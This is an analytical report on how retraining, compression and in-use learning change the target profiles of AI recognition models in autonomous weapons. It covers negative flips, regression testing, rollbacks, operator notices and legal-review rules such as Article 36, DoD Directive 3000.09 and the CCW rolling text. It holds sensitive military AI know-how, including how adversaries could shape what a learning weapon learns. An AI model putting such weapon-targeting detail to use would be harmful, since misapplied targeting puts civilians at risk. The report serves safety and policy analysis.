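Compressing a model means storing its numbers less precisely, or removing some of them, so that it runs on a smaller chip. Most scores hardly change, but a lorry that used to score 0.69 may now score 0.71, cross the threshold and become a target. The software firm Latent AI, which adapted recognition models for the US Navy's mine-hunting underwater drones, advertises a fourfold gain in speed. If a weapon uses that speed to classify more pictures of each lorry, the risk of a false match rises. An army that fits a new camera also causes a distribution shift, because every picture the model receives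 changes while the model stays the same.

The people who order a change to a target profile may be far from the operator. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced recognition models for Maven, plans to supply such models to the armed services for autonomous systems, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Its director told Defense One (2025) that it would have models for "pieces of equipment or even behaviors that we want to prioritize". The director was discussing warnings of possible threats, but if such models were used for targeting, a behaviour would be a much vaguer target type than a tank.

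CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a model swap that the Pentagon required. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Claude handles language in Maven, while other models recognise vehicles, so removing Claude would not alter a target profile, but a similar order to remove a recognition model would.

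The objects that match a profile can also change while the model stays the same, so refusing all updates doesn't keep the profile's effects constant. Suppose an army captures thirty enemy tanks and sends them into battle with its own crews. Its profile for that type of tank now matches friendly soldiers. Or suppose van drivers near the front start fitting steel cages against drones, as tank crews do, and their vans might then match a tank profile. Neither change involves an update, so the version number stays the same and no review begins. The operator may notice before the engineers do, because the changes are visible on the road.

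### Learning one target and forgetting another

Retraining can make a model worse at recognising objects it already recognises well, even if every new example is labelled correctly. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the model uses the same learned numbers to recognise every type of object, so if the new examples include no buses, nothing in the training discourages changes that make it worse at recognising buses.

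Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured how well a model that finds drones in thermal images still performs on earlier data after it is retrained on new data. They trained it on three public datasets in turn, the last of which consists almost entirely of drones that look tiny. After plain retraining on that dataset, the model had lost 90% of its performance on the first one. Its detection of large drones fell almost to zero within the first pass through the new data.

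The label stayed "drone" throughout. The model's numbers also barely changed overall, with a similarity of 0.987 out of 1 between the versions before and after, so someone comparing the two files would have expected them to behave alike. Mixing 300 older examples into the new data roughly halved the loss, though the team ran that experiment only once.

Adding target types has a similar effect. *P-SER* (Wang, Zhao and Wang, 2026) started with a radar model that could distinguish two kinds of ship, then added eight classes one at a time, including groups of radar reflectors that can resemble ships, without retraining it on examples of the earlier classes. On simulated signals, accuracy fell from 83% to 47%. Some of this fall was inevitable because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two, but a version with protections against forgetting still scored 81% after all eight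 additions.

In a test on real radar measurements, even the protected model often misclassified ships it had learned early as classes it had learned later. This kind of error could be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose developers add a type of armoured car to the targets of a model that already recognises buses as harmless. If the model tends to misclassify older classes as the newest one, it may start to identify some buses as armoured cars. The operator would see only that armoured cars had been added to the target list, and would have no reason to worry about buses.

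Incomplete labels can cause the same confusion. Annotators preparing pictures for a new target type may mark only that type, so a street scene might contain one labelled rocket launcher and several unlabelled tanks and buses. *Symbiosis-Inspired Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Object Detection* (2026) explains that training then tends to teach the model to treat objects of previously learned types as background or assign them to the new type.

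### When the system labels its own training data

A developer who works on drones for Ukraine's National Guard says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that labels matter far more than the quality of the model, and that labelling and cleaning data take more time and money than anything except training. This gives developers a reason to automate labelling. *Learning on the Fly* (2026), for example, describes an indoor drone whose developers saved on annotation by having a larger model produce the labels. The drone's model can then learn the larger model's mistakes.

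The risk is greater when a system learns from its own output. Suppose the tank recogniser saves every picture that scores above 0.9 as a new example of a tank. Some of those pictures will show lorries carrying pipes. Retraining on them raises the scores of similar lorries, so more of them pass 0.9 and enter the next batch. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes this loop and notes that nothing corrects it, because the biased model is the only labeller. Using a copy of the model that changes more slowly to supply the labels slows the drift but does not end the loop.

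A model retrained on pictures it labelled itself can appear to its developers to be improving. It grows more confident, and if they also test it on pictures it labelled, its measured accuracy may rise. But a tank that the model never recognises never enters the training data as a tank, so the model can't learn from missing it.

People can break the loop by checking the model's labels. CSIS reports that Maven's interface lets users validate what the recognition models have marked. The check works only if users look carefully, and automation bias makes that less likely. If a hurried analyst accepts a wrong "tank" label, the error may enter the training data, where later developers will trust it because a person approved it.

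### Updates in days

Most public figures on the pace of updates come from governments and suppliers with an interest in seeming fast. The US Navy's Project AMMO uses recognition models on underwater drones to find mines. Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, for Reuters, that teaching these models a new kind of mine used to take up to six months. The supplier, Domino Data Lab, which won a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April, says it has cut this to days. Its chief operating officer said the Navy could take drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic and, in a week instead of a year, prepare them to find Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

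According to *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a product description from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, the project's software must support monitoring models after deployment, retrieving data, retraining quickly and adapting models to particular hardware. One update can therefore combine several of the changes in the table, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a new error. But the project's drones search for mines, so a false alarm mostly wastes time.

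Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) describes how the company updates Aegis, the combat system that links a warship's radars to its weapons. Data from each mission goes to the company, where specialists use it to produce new "weights" files. These files hold learned numbers that, among other things, help the radar separate threats from other objects. The process takes hours or days instead of weeks or months, because the ship no longer needs a full software upgrade. Those upgrades were slow partly because they required extensive testing and certification, much of which the company says it has automated.

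The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wants this kind of speed everywhere. In a January memo, it called for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" (Department of War, 2026). It wants the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, though this goal seems to concern general-purpose models more than the recogniser in a missile. It also wants to replace components "at commercial velocity", with enough documentation for another company to fit them without the main contractor's help. The people who know the old component's weaknesses might then not be involved in replacing it. Testing and certification are among the areas where the department wants to remove "blockers".

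Ukraine has the most pressing reason to hurry. The innovation cycle at the front lasts months, or sometimes weeks, according to *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, from the Washington think tank CEPA. In January 2026 Ukraine launched the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers train and test military models on real data, including thermal images of attack drones. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

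Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported that Ukraine opened its battlefield data to allies as well in March. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the data included millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights and was constantly growing.

Reports differ on what the allies can see. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, reports for the German broadcaster DW that governments and companies have direct access to more than two million hours of footage. According to Euromaidan Press, Fedorov said that partners could train models without direct access to sensitive information. Developers who can't see the images can't easily check them for misleading patterns, such as most of the tanks standing in mud. Sharing data can also spread mistakes. If a hundred companies train on the same mislabelled lorries, an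 army that changes supplier may get the same error again.

None of these figures shows how often developers replace the recognition model on a particular Ukrainian drone, or what they tell its pilot about the change.

### Weapons that learn while deployed

With every kind of update described so far, someone could examine the new version before the weapon used it. In-use learning removes that step because the system changes its own model while deployed, without a person releasing the new version.

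Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, makes a legal case for allowing a target profile to change after the weapon is fielded. Hua argues that military staff are overwhelmed with data and their plans lag behind events, while a learning weapon could adjust to what it encounters and might estimate civilian harm more accurately than people can. Hua also thinks human control can make compliance with the law worse, and finds it far from clear that the duty of constant care requires any minimum level of human control.

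Hua would therefore ask whether the weapon can be reasonably predicted to comply with international humanitarian law, a standard Alan Schuller had proposed. Hua adds a duty to make compliance as likely as feasible. Humans would exercise control mainly during design and testing, including trials with different operators. Hua treats such weapons as future systems and wants states to judge them case by case.

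Hua's main example of what learning can achieve is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that taught itself the board game Go and far surpassed human players. But AlphaGo Zero learned before its matches, in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. A weapon that learns in the field usually can't find out whether a lorry it destroyed was carrying soldiers, so it would have to learn largely from its own guesses.

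Research on ordinary images shows that a model can become less reliable when it keeps adapting using its own labels. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) explains that these labels can become inaccurate as conditions keep shifting, and that the errors accumulate. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports tests of a classifier adapting to a stream of degraded photographs in which the mix of objects kept changing. All three runs with cautious settings stayed stable, but four of the eight runs with aggressive settings collapsed, as the classifier sorted the pictures into fewer and fewer classes.

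A stabilising method prevented every collapse, so failure is not inevitable. But a model's confidence scores can stay high while it is failing. In a related test where two of three runs collapsed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 73 percentage points, so a confidence threshold would have offered little protection.

The ICRC's objection would apply even if the learning usually went well. In a 2016 report that Hua quotes, the ICRC called learning systems "by definition, unpredictable". If a commander activates the weapon at eleven o'clock and the profile changes at noon, the legal judgment made at activation was about the old profile. Hua acknowledges that many states endorse rules requiring human approval before force is used, and the treaty talks have considered limits on real-time machine learning.

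Hua could reply that the commander need not foresee the profile, only that the weapon will obey the law. That standard is coherent, but someone has to show that the weapon meets it, and test results describe only the version that was tested. Lundgren and Wood think that weapons able to learn in real time almost certainly can't go through the testing that armed forces need before fielding them. They therefore oppose making such learning part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, since that would decide much of the debate in advance.

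Copies of the weapon would also diverge. After a week, one that had flown over muddy farmland and one that had flown over a town might respond to different things, though both had left the factory with the same operator's page. An enemy could influence what the weapons learned by choosing what to expose them to.

No fielded weapon is publicly known to rewrite its own target profile during use. Radars have long adjusted their sensitivity to rain and waves, but they can do this with a formula that people wrote and can inspect. Aegis may be the nearest documented case. Lockheed Martin advertises that it "learns from every mission", but by the company's account, specialists process the data away from the ship to update the weights. The company and the Navy want to do this on board so that the system can learn in "almost realtime". That would be learning during use only if the ship could use each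 new file without a person releasing it first, and Lockheed Martin does not specify whether it could.

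## How to test and review an update before it is used

An army that receives a retrained model has to decide whether the new version should replace the old one, and whether the weapon has changed enough to need another legal review. An overall test score is a poor guide to either decision, because a model can improve on average while getting much worse at telling one kind of civilian vehicle from a tank.

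### Fewer errors, but more tractors mistaken for tanks

Suppose testers have 1,000 pictures, each of a different vehicle. They count an error when the model misses a tank or mistakes another vehicle for one. The old version makes 100 errors and the new version makes 70. The update corrects 60 of the old errors, but it also adds 30 negative flips, which are errors on pictures that the old version got right.

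The testers first check whether the improvement could be luck. McNemar's test uses only the 90 pictures that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two versions were equally good, those 90 should split about evenly. With *b* corrections and *c* negative flips, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A value that high would occur by chance alone only about twice in a thousand tests, so the new version is very probably more accurate on this mix of vehicles. The results for each type of vehicle are less reassuring.

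| Vehicles | Old errors | Corrected | Negative flips | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tanks | 38 | 17 | 4 | 25 |
| 700 cars, vans and lorries | 60 | 42 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 farm vehicles | 2 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The old version mistook 2% of farm vehicles for tanks, and the new one mistakes 25%. McNemar's statistic for the farm vehicles alone is about 21, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The usual summary figures don't show the problem, because the detection rate rises from 81% to 87.5% and the overall false alarm rate falls from 7.8% to 5.6%.

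Whether the update is safer depends on where the army uses it. The expected number of wrong matches falls from 17 to 6 among 200 cars, vans and lorries, but rises from 4 to 50 among 200 farm vehicles at harvest time.

A rule that accepts any version with fewer errors would release this update everywhere. A better rule sets a limit for each type of object, for example that the weapon may mistake no more than 3% of any type of civilian vehicle for a target. The update would then fail, and the army could send it back to the developers or release it only for places without farm vehicles. The limits should be set before the test, because it is easy to excuse errors on tractors once the other results look good. Setting them also means deciding how much harm to risk, so engineers shouldn't do it alone.

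Checking many types separately creates some false warnings. If testers compare 50 types and accept a 5% risk of a false warning on each, two or three types will seem to have changed even if none has. The testers can photograph more vehicles of those types and repeat the comparison. For rare types, a small sample may also miss a real change.

### Why better models make new mistakes

Negative flips can appear even when the training data stays the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but started training from different random numbers. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one model with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong without improving overall accuracy.

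That percentage is a negative flip rate, which Yan and colleagues define as the share of all test cases that flip from right to wrong. In the tank example it is 3%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, divides by the cases that the old version got right, which would give 3.3%. The difference is small here but grows as the old version's accuracy falls, so an army comparing two contractors should check which definition each one uses.

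Developers can reduce negative flips during training. In Yan and colleagues' focal distillation method, the new model learns both to predict the labels and to reproduce the old model's outputs, with six times as much weight on examples the old model got right. In one test, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging 16 models for each version cut the negative flip rate to 1.70%, but that takes about 16 times as much computing power, which a small drone may not have.

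Focal distillation helped much less when the list of types grew. Going from 500 types to 1,000 produced a negative flip rate of 8.05% on the original types, and the method lowered it only to about 7%. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain that extra types shrink the margin by which the right label beats its closest rival. During training they add a bonus to the new types' scores, so that the model has to learn wider margins for the old types, and they remove the bonus afterwards. The new model also learns from both the old model and a separately trained one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this cut the negative flip rate from 9.15% to about 6%. That is a useful reduction, but on about one picture in seventeen the new model was still wrong where the old one had been right. If developers add "armoured car"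 to a weapon's target types, testers therefore have to retest buses and tractors as well as armoured cars.

Forbidding negative flips altogether, as an army might prefer, leaves little room for improvement. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that capped the rate of negative flips during training, at zero or some small number. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) report the effect of a zero limit in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*. Working at the Japanese company Fujitsu, they tried to repair a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes, adjusting only a small set of its learned numbers. When they tried to rule out new errors on both the training and the test pictures, they could correct very few old ones, sometimes one and sometimes none.

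New errors were harder to avoid when the team repaired mistakes on partly hidden cars than on cars seen from the front or back, probably because a car can be hidden in so many ways. The method also counted every correction as equally valuable, so it favoured easy and common cases over rare ones. Ambulances are rare in most collections of vehicle pictures, so strict limits on new errors for ambulances and looser ones for types of lorry that resemble each other would make more sense than a ban on all new errors.

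Nobody has found a way to reliably predict which answers will flip. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips tended to occur on pictures where the models were uncertain, but uncertainty did not clearly separate these pictures from others. According to Ricci and colleagues, even confident answers can flip, for example when a model relies on a misleading pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* likewise found no universal signal for language models. Testers therefore have to run both versions on the same pictures and compare the answers.

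### From the test library to the front

In a regression test, testers run the old and new versions on the same library of labelled pictures and list every answer that changed. The library should include decoys, camouflage and any object that an earlier version wrongly struck. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can lose resistance to manipulated inputs as well as accuracy on ordinary ones, so a new version may identify a decoy as a target when the old one did not. Testers also need to use the weapon's own chip and threshold, since compressing the model can change which objects match.

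Once the pictures exist, a model that processes ten a second can get through 12,000 in 20 minutes. Gaps in the library cause more trouble than computing time. If the invented library had contained no farm vehicles, the test would have shown the update cutting errors from 98 to 45, and the testers would have had no reason to hold it back. A library also becomes less useful as a test when developers use it to choose among candidate versions, because they may pick one that suits those particular pictures. Testers should therefore keep part of the library secret and add to it regularly.

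The next step is a trial in what software engineers call shadow mode. Both versions receive the same sensor pictures, but only the old one controls the weapon, while the new one records what it would have struck. People then need to label only the objects for which the two versions give different results. If that happens with 2% of 10,000 vehicles, they have 200 pictures to examine.

Such a trial won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, like the 40 errors that remained after the hypothetical update. It is also hard to run on a drone that explodes when it reaches its target. Testers could instead fly the new model over the same roads on an unarmed reconnaissance drone, or run it on old footage, though footage from the spring won't contain combine harvesters.

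In a staged release, the army gives the new version to a few weapons first and to the rest only if the results stay within limits it has set in advance. Starting in an evacuated valley limits the risk to civilians, but it can't show whether the new version mistakes tractors for tanks, because there are no tractors there. Starting in working farmland would provide that evidence by putting farmers at risk. Every early use is also a real attack that must be lawful in its own right. Staging can catch faults that earlier tests missed, such as a camera that overheats, but it can't replace those tests.

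If an update goes wrong, the army needs to be able to reinstall the old version, which engineers call a rollback. It also has to restore the old threshold, target types and operator's page, because otherwise the weapon runs a combination that nobody has tested. A rollback can't reach a drone that has lost its radio link, which is another reason to keep missions short. Rolling back is also little help if the army replaced the old version because it was failing.

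All of these steps require records. For each version, the army should store the training data, the test results and the name of the officer who approved it. Each weapon should log which version made each match, and load only model files that carry the army's digital signature. After a wrong strike, investigators could find every other weapon with the same version and ground it. Without these records, a unit might fly two versions side by side and rely on one operator's page for both.

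### Telling operators what has changed

People who know a system well can do worse after an update that makes it more accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game in which they received AI advice on whether objects were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and neither gained nor lost money if they ignored the advice.

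The adviser was right 80% of the time at first, and the workers gradually learned which objects it got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. When the update only removed errors, the workers' results improved. When the update also introduced errors on new kinds of object, they did worse than with no update, because they had to learn again when to distrust the adviser.

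A commander is in a harder position than these workers, who saw the result of every decision, because the commander may never find out what the weapon struck. If the old version worked well around farms all summer, the commander has good reason to trust it there. A message that "accuracy has improved by three percentage points" would only strengthen that trust.

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one still gets right. In the tank example, compatibility is 97% overall (870 of 900) but only 76% for farm vehicles (74 of 98). In one of their tests, on predicting deaths in hospital, a model trained on 5,000 cases instead of 200 was more accurate but kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. Adding a penalty for new errors during training improved compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

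A notice to operators should show the cases that changed most. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people. Participants corrected a software agent as it moved around a simple grid, then decided whether to accept an updated version. The researchers warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse. Some participants saw both versions on the board they had just given feedback on, and others on a board where the versions' scores differed most.

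When the update had made the agent worse overall, the first group judged it correctly 42.0% of the time and the second group 72.7%. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations, so an army can't rely on operators to recognize an uninformative one. The participants were not experts, and a grid is much simpler than a battlefield, but the result suggests a better message for the invented update. The message would start with pictures of the newly misidentified tractors, with the two error rates beside them, and then show where the new version does better.

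### When a changed model counts as a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't define "new". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that more than 170 states are party to it, but cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. The United States is not a party but conducts reviews as a matter of policy.

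Buchan thinks an existing weapon counts as new after a material change, and that reviewers have to judge case by case whether a change is material. Making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not require a review, but changing software from passively defending a state's own networks to pursuing attackers on theirs would. Retraining a recognition model falls between these examples, because the weapon's purpose stays the same but the set of things it will strike may change.

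US Army policy has a similar test. Soldiers invalidate a weapon's original legal opinion if they modify the weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, according to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a 2025 Lieber Institute article by the Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough. The table compares this test with others that Buchan collects.

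| Source of the test | What calls for a new review | The update that mistakes tractors for tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Buchan | A material change | Probably, if the reviewers see the results for farm vehicles |
| ICRC guide, 2006 | A change that alters the weapon's function, or a later modification of a reviewed weapon | Yes, if read literally |
| British defence ministry, 2016 | Any change in use or capability | Probably |
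| Australian guide, 2024 | Review continues while the weapon is in service | Lawyers should already be involved |
| US Army | A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | Arguable, since the use is the same but the effects on farms are not |

Read literally, the ICRC's test would require a legal review of every retrained model, including one that has only learned to recognise a tank in snow. Buchan's test avoids this, but reviewers can't apply it until someone has compared the updated model with the previous version. Comparing the model files is not enough, because two versions with nearly identical parameters can behave very differently.

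A test based on effects would be more practical. When lawyers approve the first version, they could record the results they relied on, such as a false alarm rate of no more than 3% for any type of civilian vehicle in daylight. An update that stays within those limits would need only the regression test and an officer's approval. One that exceeds a limit, adds a target type or allows use in a new kind of terrain would go back to the lawyers. The invented update would go back even though it makes fewer errors. States disagree about how far a new treaty should regulate such modifications.

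A legal review may still do little to stop a weapon from mistaking tractors for tanks. According to the Lieber Institute article, American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. A weapon whose model mistakes a quarter of farm vehicles for tanks might well pass all three tests, because forces could still use it lawfully in a desert. The reviewers can also recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement. For this weapon, the most useful recommendation would be a ban on using it near farms.

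### The American retesting rule

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that any change to a system after its first round of operational testing undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools where feasible and must look for new operating states. If they find one, the Pentagon's operational test office can order more tests.

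This rule fits conventional software better than a learned target profile. The directive defines an operating state as a variable reflecting the status of the system, such as whether it is searching or attacking. A retrained model may have the same operating states as before and still misclassify tractors as tanks. Whether its accuracy on tractors counts as a critical safety feature is also debatable. The Congressional Research Service reads the rule more broadly, as requiring a check that the system can still operate as intended after a change due to machine learning. The narrower reading could let an army skip the comparison by vehicle type.

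Other parts of the directive help fill this gap. The military services must monitor whether changes to the design or the operational environment call for more testing. That would include cases where the model stays the same but van drivers start fitting steel cages to their vehicles. The services must also conduct legal reviews of modifications. Senior officials must approve a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. If that approval was vague, many updates can therefore go ahead without a new one. The requirement doesn't apply to defensive weapons that are exempt from senior review.

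A recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver of the senior review. On a plain reading, such a waiver doesn't cover the retesting rule, which is in a different section. Coons and Reed's U.S. Senate bill would write the retesting rule into law almost word for word. It would also let an under secretary temporarily waive an updated legal review, even for more than a year, if the system is responding to a real conflict. Developers could retrain a model dozens of times in that period.

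### Learning between two reviews

Before a weapon that learns during use is deployed, reviewers would have to foresee everything it might learn, which is hardly possible unless its designers limit the learning very tightly. Some lawyers therefore propose to review such weapons repeatedly while they are in service. But Article 36 reviews are meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and between repeated reviews a weapon may fight for days with a profile that nobody has approved.

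Periodic reviews could still satisfy the treaty if each one covered the weapon's current behaviour and everything it could reasonably be expected to learn before the next review. Engineers would have to restrict the learning to what the review had covered. The weapon could then get better at an approved task without a new review, provided the improvement didn't raise the risk of unlawful harm. For example, it might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank. If it learned to attack closer to civilians than the original review had assumed, lawyers would have to examine it again.

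That distinction is much harder to apply to recognition than to aiming. A weapon that learns to recognise tanks under camouflage nets might also start to mistake lorries under tarpaulins for tanks. The first change improves an approved task and the second raises the risk to civilians, but both may come from the same adjustment to the model, and only a test could distinguish them. A safer form of learning would only add situations in which the weapon holds fire, though holding fire can also do harm if the weapon is supposed to protect a ship.

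### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. Developers want to retrain these programs, but applying again for every significant change would be slow. In 2022, Congress therefore let the agency approve a plan for future changes together with the device, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024.

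The manufacturer's plan has to describe the intended changes, how each will be carried out and tested, and their benefits and risks. The testing part covers the data, the retraining procedure, the pass marks and how users will learn of the update. The manufacturer can then release changes that follow the plan without submitting a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

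For the tank recogniser, reviewers could approve in advance any retraining on new pictures of the same target types in the same kinds of terrain. Each version would have to pass a test on a library that the contractor has never seen, stay within a limit on how often it mistakes each civilian type for a target, and reach operators with a notice of what had changed. An update that teaches the model to recognise camouflaged tanks could then go out as soon as it passed. One that mistakes 25% of farm vehicles for tanks would fail, and nobody would need to argue about whether the change was material.

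Moyes objects to approving in advance a weapon's capacity to change. This objection would apply to a plan that merely permitted retraining. Limiting the results of retraining answers it better, because a version that exceeds the limits loses its approval.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas armies review their own weapons, usually in secret. Hospitals can often find out later whether a patient had a tumour, but an army may never learn what its drone hit. Unlike a tumour, an enemy can also change its appearance to defeat an update, so a plan for a weapon would go out of date faster than a medical one and should probably expire after months rather than years.

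### When the old model is failing

While an update is being tested, soldiers keep using the old version or do without the weapon. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons stop recognising them. They argue that forces should be able to update such weapons quickly in the field, sometimes in hours. But the Army's legal reviews go through a central office, which McKee and Colclough call a "single point of failure" that can't keep pace.

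Suppose the tyres cut the detection rate from 90% to 50%, and that 100 tanks and 200 farm vehicles pass through the area in a week. In a week's delay, the weapons would miss about 40 more tanks. Releasing the update untested, with the flaw that makes it mistake some tractors for tanks, would add about 46 wrong matches among the farm vehicles. The missed tanks may kill soldiers or shell a town, though other weapons might stop some of them. The wrong matches may lead the weapons to kill farmers, and the army wouldn't know about that risk when it released the update.

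Until the tests are complete, the army could release the new version only in places where scouts have found no civilian vehicles. It could also have a person confirm each target, if the radio link holds. If the old model has started to strike civilian vehicles, the commander can stop using it at once without a lawyer's approval.

Changes that can only reduce the number of matches should get a faster review. An army could raise the threshold, remove a target type, or add a separate filter that can veto a strike but never start one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* applies the same principle to a model that answers questions. Its method does not change the existing answers and adds only the ability to decline, with a limit on how many correct answers may be lost. In a weapon, the loss would be missed targets, so even the faster review needs to include a test if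 people depend on the weapon for their defence.

McKee and Colclough propose three ways to speed up the reviews. Lawyers in combat units could conduct the first review, commanders in the theatre of war could approve modifications to a system that headquarters has already reviewed, or a central board could put urgent cases first, with AI software to help sort the cases. The second proposal suits limits agreed in advance, because the lawyers in the theatre would only have to check the new results against those limits. Leaving more to the unit is riskier because, as Buchan warns, commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI and may be unable to consult experts who do have it.

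The army can do much of the slow work in peacetime, by building the picture library, setting the limits and training the officers who will apply them. When the tyres appear, soldiers would still need to photograph some of the altered tanks and people would have to label the pictures, but rerunning the old tests would take less than an hour. Urgency is therefore a weak excuse for skipping those tests, even when there is a good case for postponing the full legal review.

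## Whether states should require predictability and explainability

An army can adopt or waive its own tests, but an international rule would be harder to waive and would also apply to the enemy's weapons. From 2024 to 2026 the CCW expert group tried to agree on what such a rule might contain, working from a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between sessions. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a phrase that all the others want.

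An earlier draft called for the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", a phrase that was particularly important for learned target profiles. It was gone by December 2025 and back by July 2026. In September, states began to challenge it again.

### Four words applied to a tank recogniser

States argued about the four words without agreeing on what they meant. A speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the afternoon session on 3 September. The table paraphrases these definitions and applies them to the invented tank recogniser.

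| Word | Nottingham's definition | What an army could show |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | People can record, keep and reconstruct the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour | A log of the picture, score and model version behind each match |
| Reliable | The probability that the system works correctly and has the expected effects | 80 of 100 tanks recognised, and 20 of 1,000 other vehicles wrongly matched |
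| Predictable | People can anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | A forecast of right and wrong matches on a given road, checked by a trial on similar roads |
| Explainable | People can understand its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | An account of why lorries carrying pipes look like tanks to the model |

A system can have one of these properties without another. A model that always mistakes lorries carrying pipes for tanks is unreliable around a builder's yard, but its behaviour there is predictable. If a model scores 96% on familiar ground, it is reliable in that test, but its users may still not know what it will do in a wood. Traceability is technically the easiest of the four to achieve because it mostly requires good record-keeping, although a drone that explodes has to transmit its log beforehand.

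The speaker also wanted the words in this order, with traceability first. That order makes sense for a learned profile because testers need records to measure how often the model is wrong, and they need those measurements before they can forecast anything.

### The December text without the four words

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), in its version of 18 December 2025, contained none of the four words but kept much of their purpose. It would have prohibited using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Under the text, states should also ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.

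This wording treats predictability as a property of an attack rather than of a machine, which seems right. It also brings the draft close to the view that tests and limits on use are enough. Under another provision, which brings it closer still, states should test a weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train and instruct its users to ensure that people understand its capabilities and limitations. This would not require anyone to find out what pattern the model had learned.

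Two further provisions dealt with change. Under the first, the system should not be able to modify its "mission parameters" significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". How far this restricts learning during use depends on what counts as a mission parameter. If the term means the settings a commander chooses, such as tanks as the target type, an area of four square kilometres, a duration of thirty minutes and a limit of three strikes, a weapon could learn to classify lorries under tarpaulins as tanks without changing any of them. A state could then argue that such a weapon complied, and critics would have to rely on the requirement that people can anticipate the effects. Referring to the target profile in the provision would have closed this gap.

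Under the draft's second provision, states should review any changes people make to a weapon that significantly affect how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. This would cover the hypothetical update that makes the weapon confuse tractors with tanks, but the draft did not call for the comparison that would reveal such a change.

The December text also recommended the reviews, tests and training, saying that states "should" do them "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked the group to delete the reference to additional obligations, because the campaign wanted the whole list to become the basis for legal rules.

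### The afternoon of 3 September

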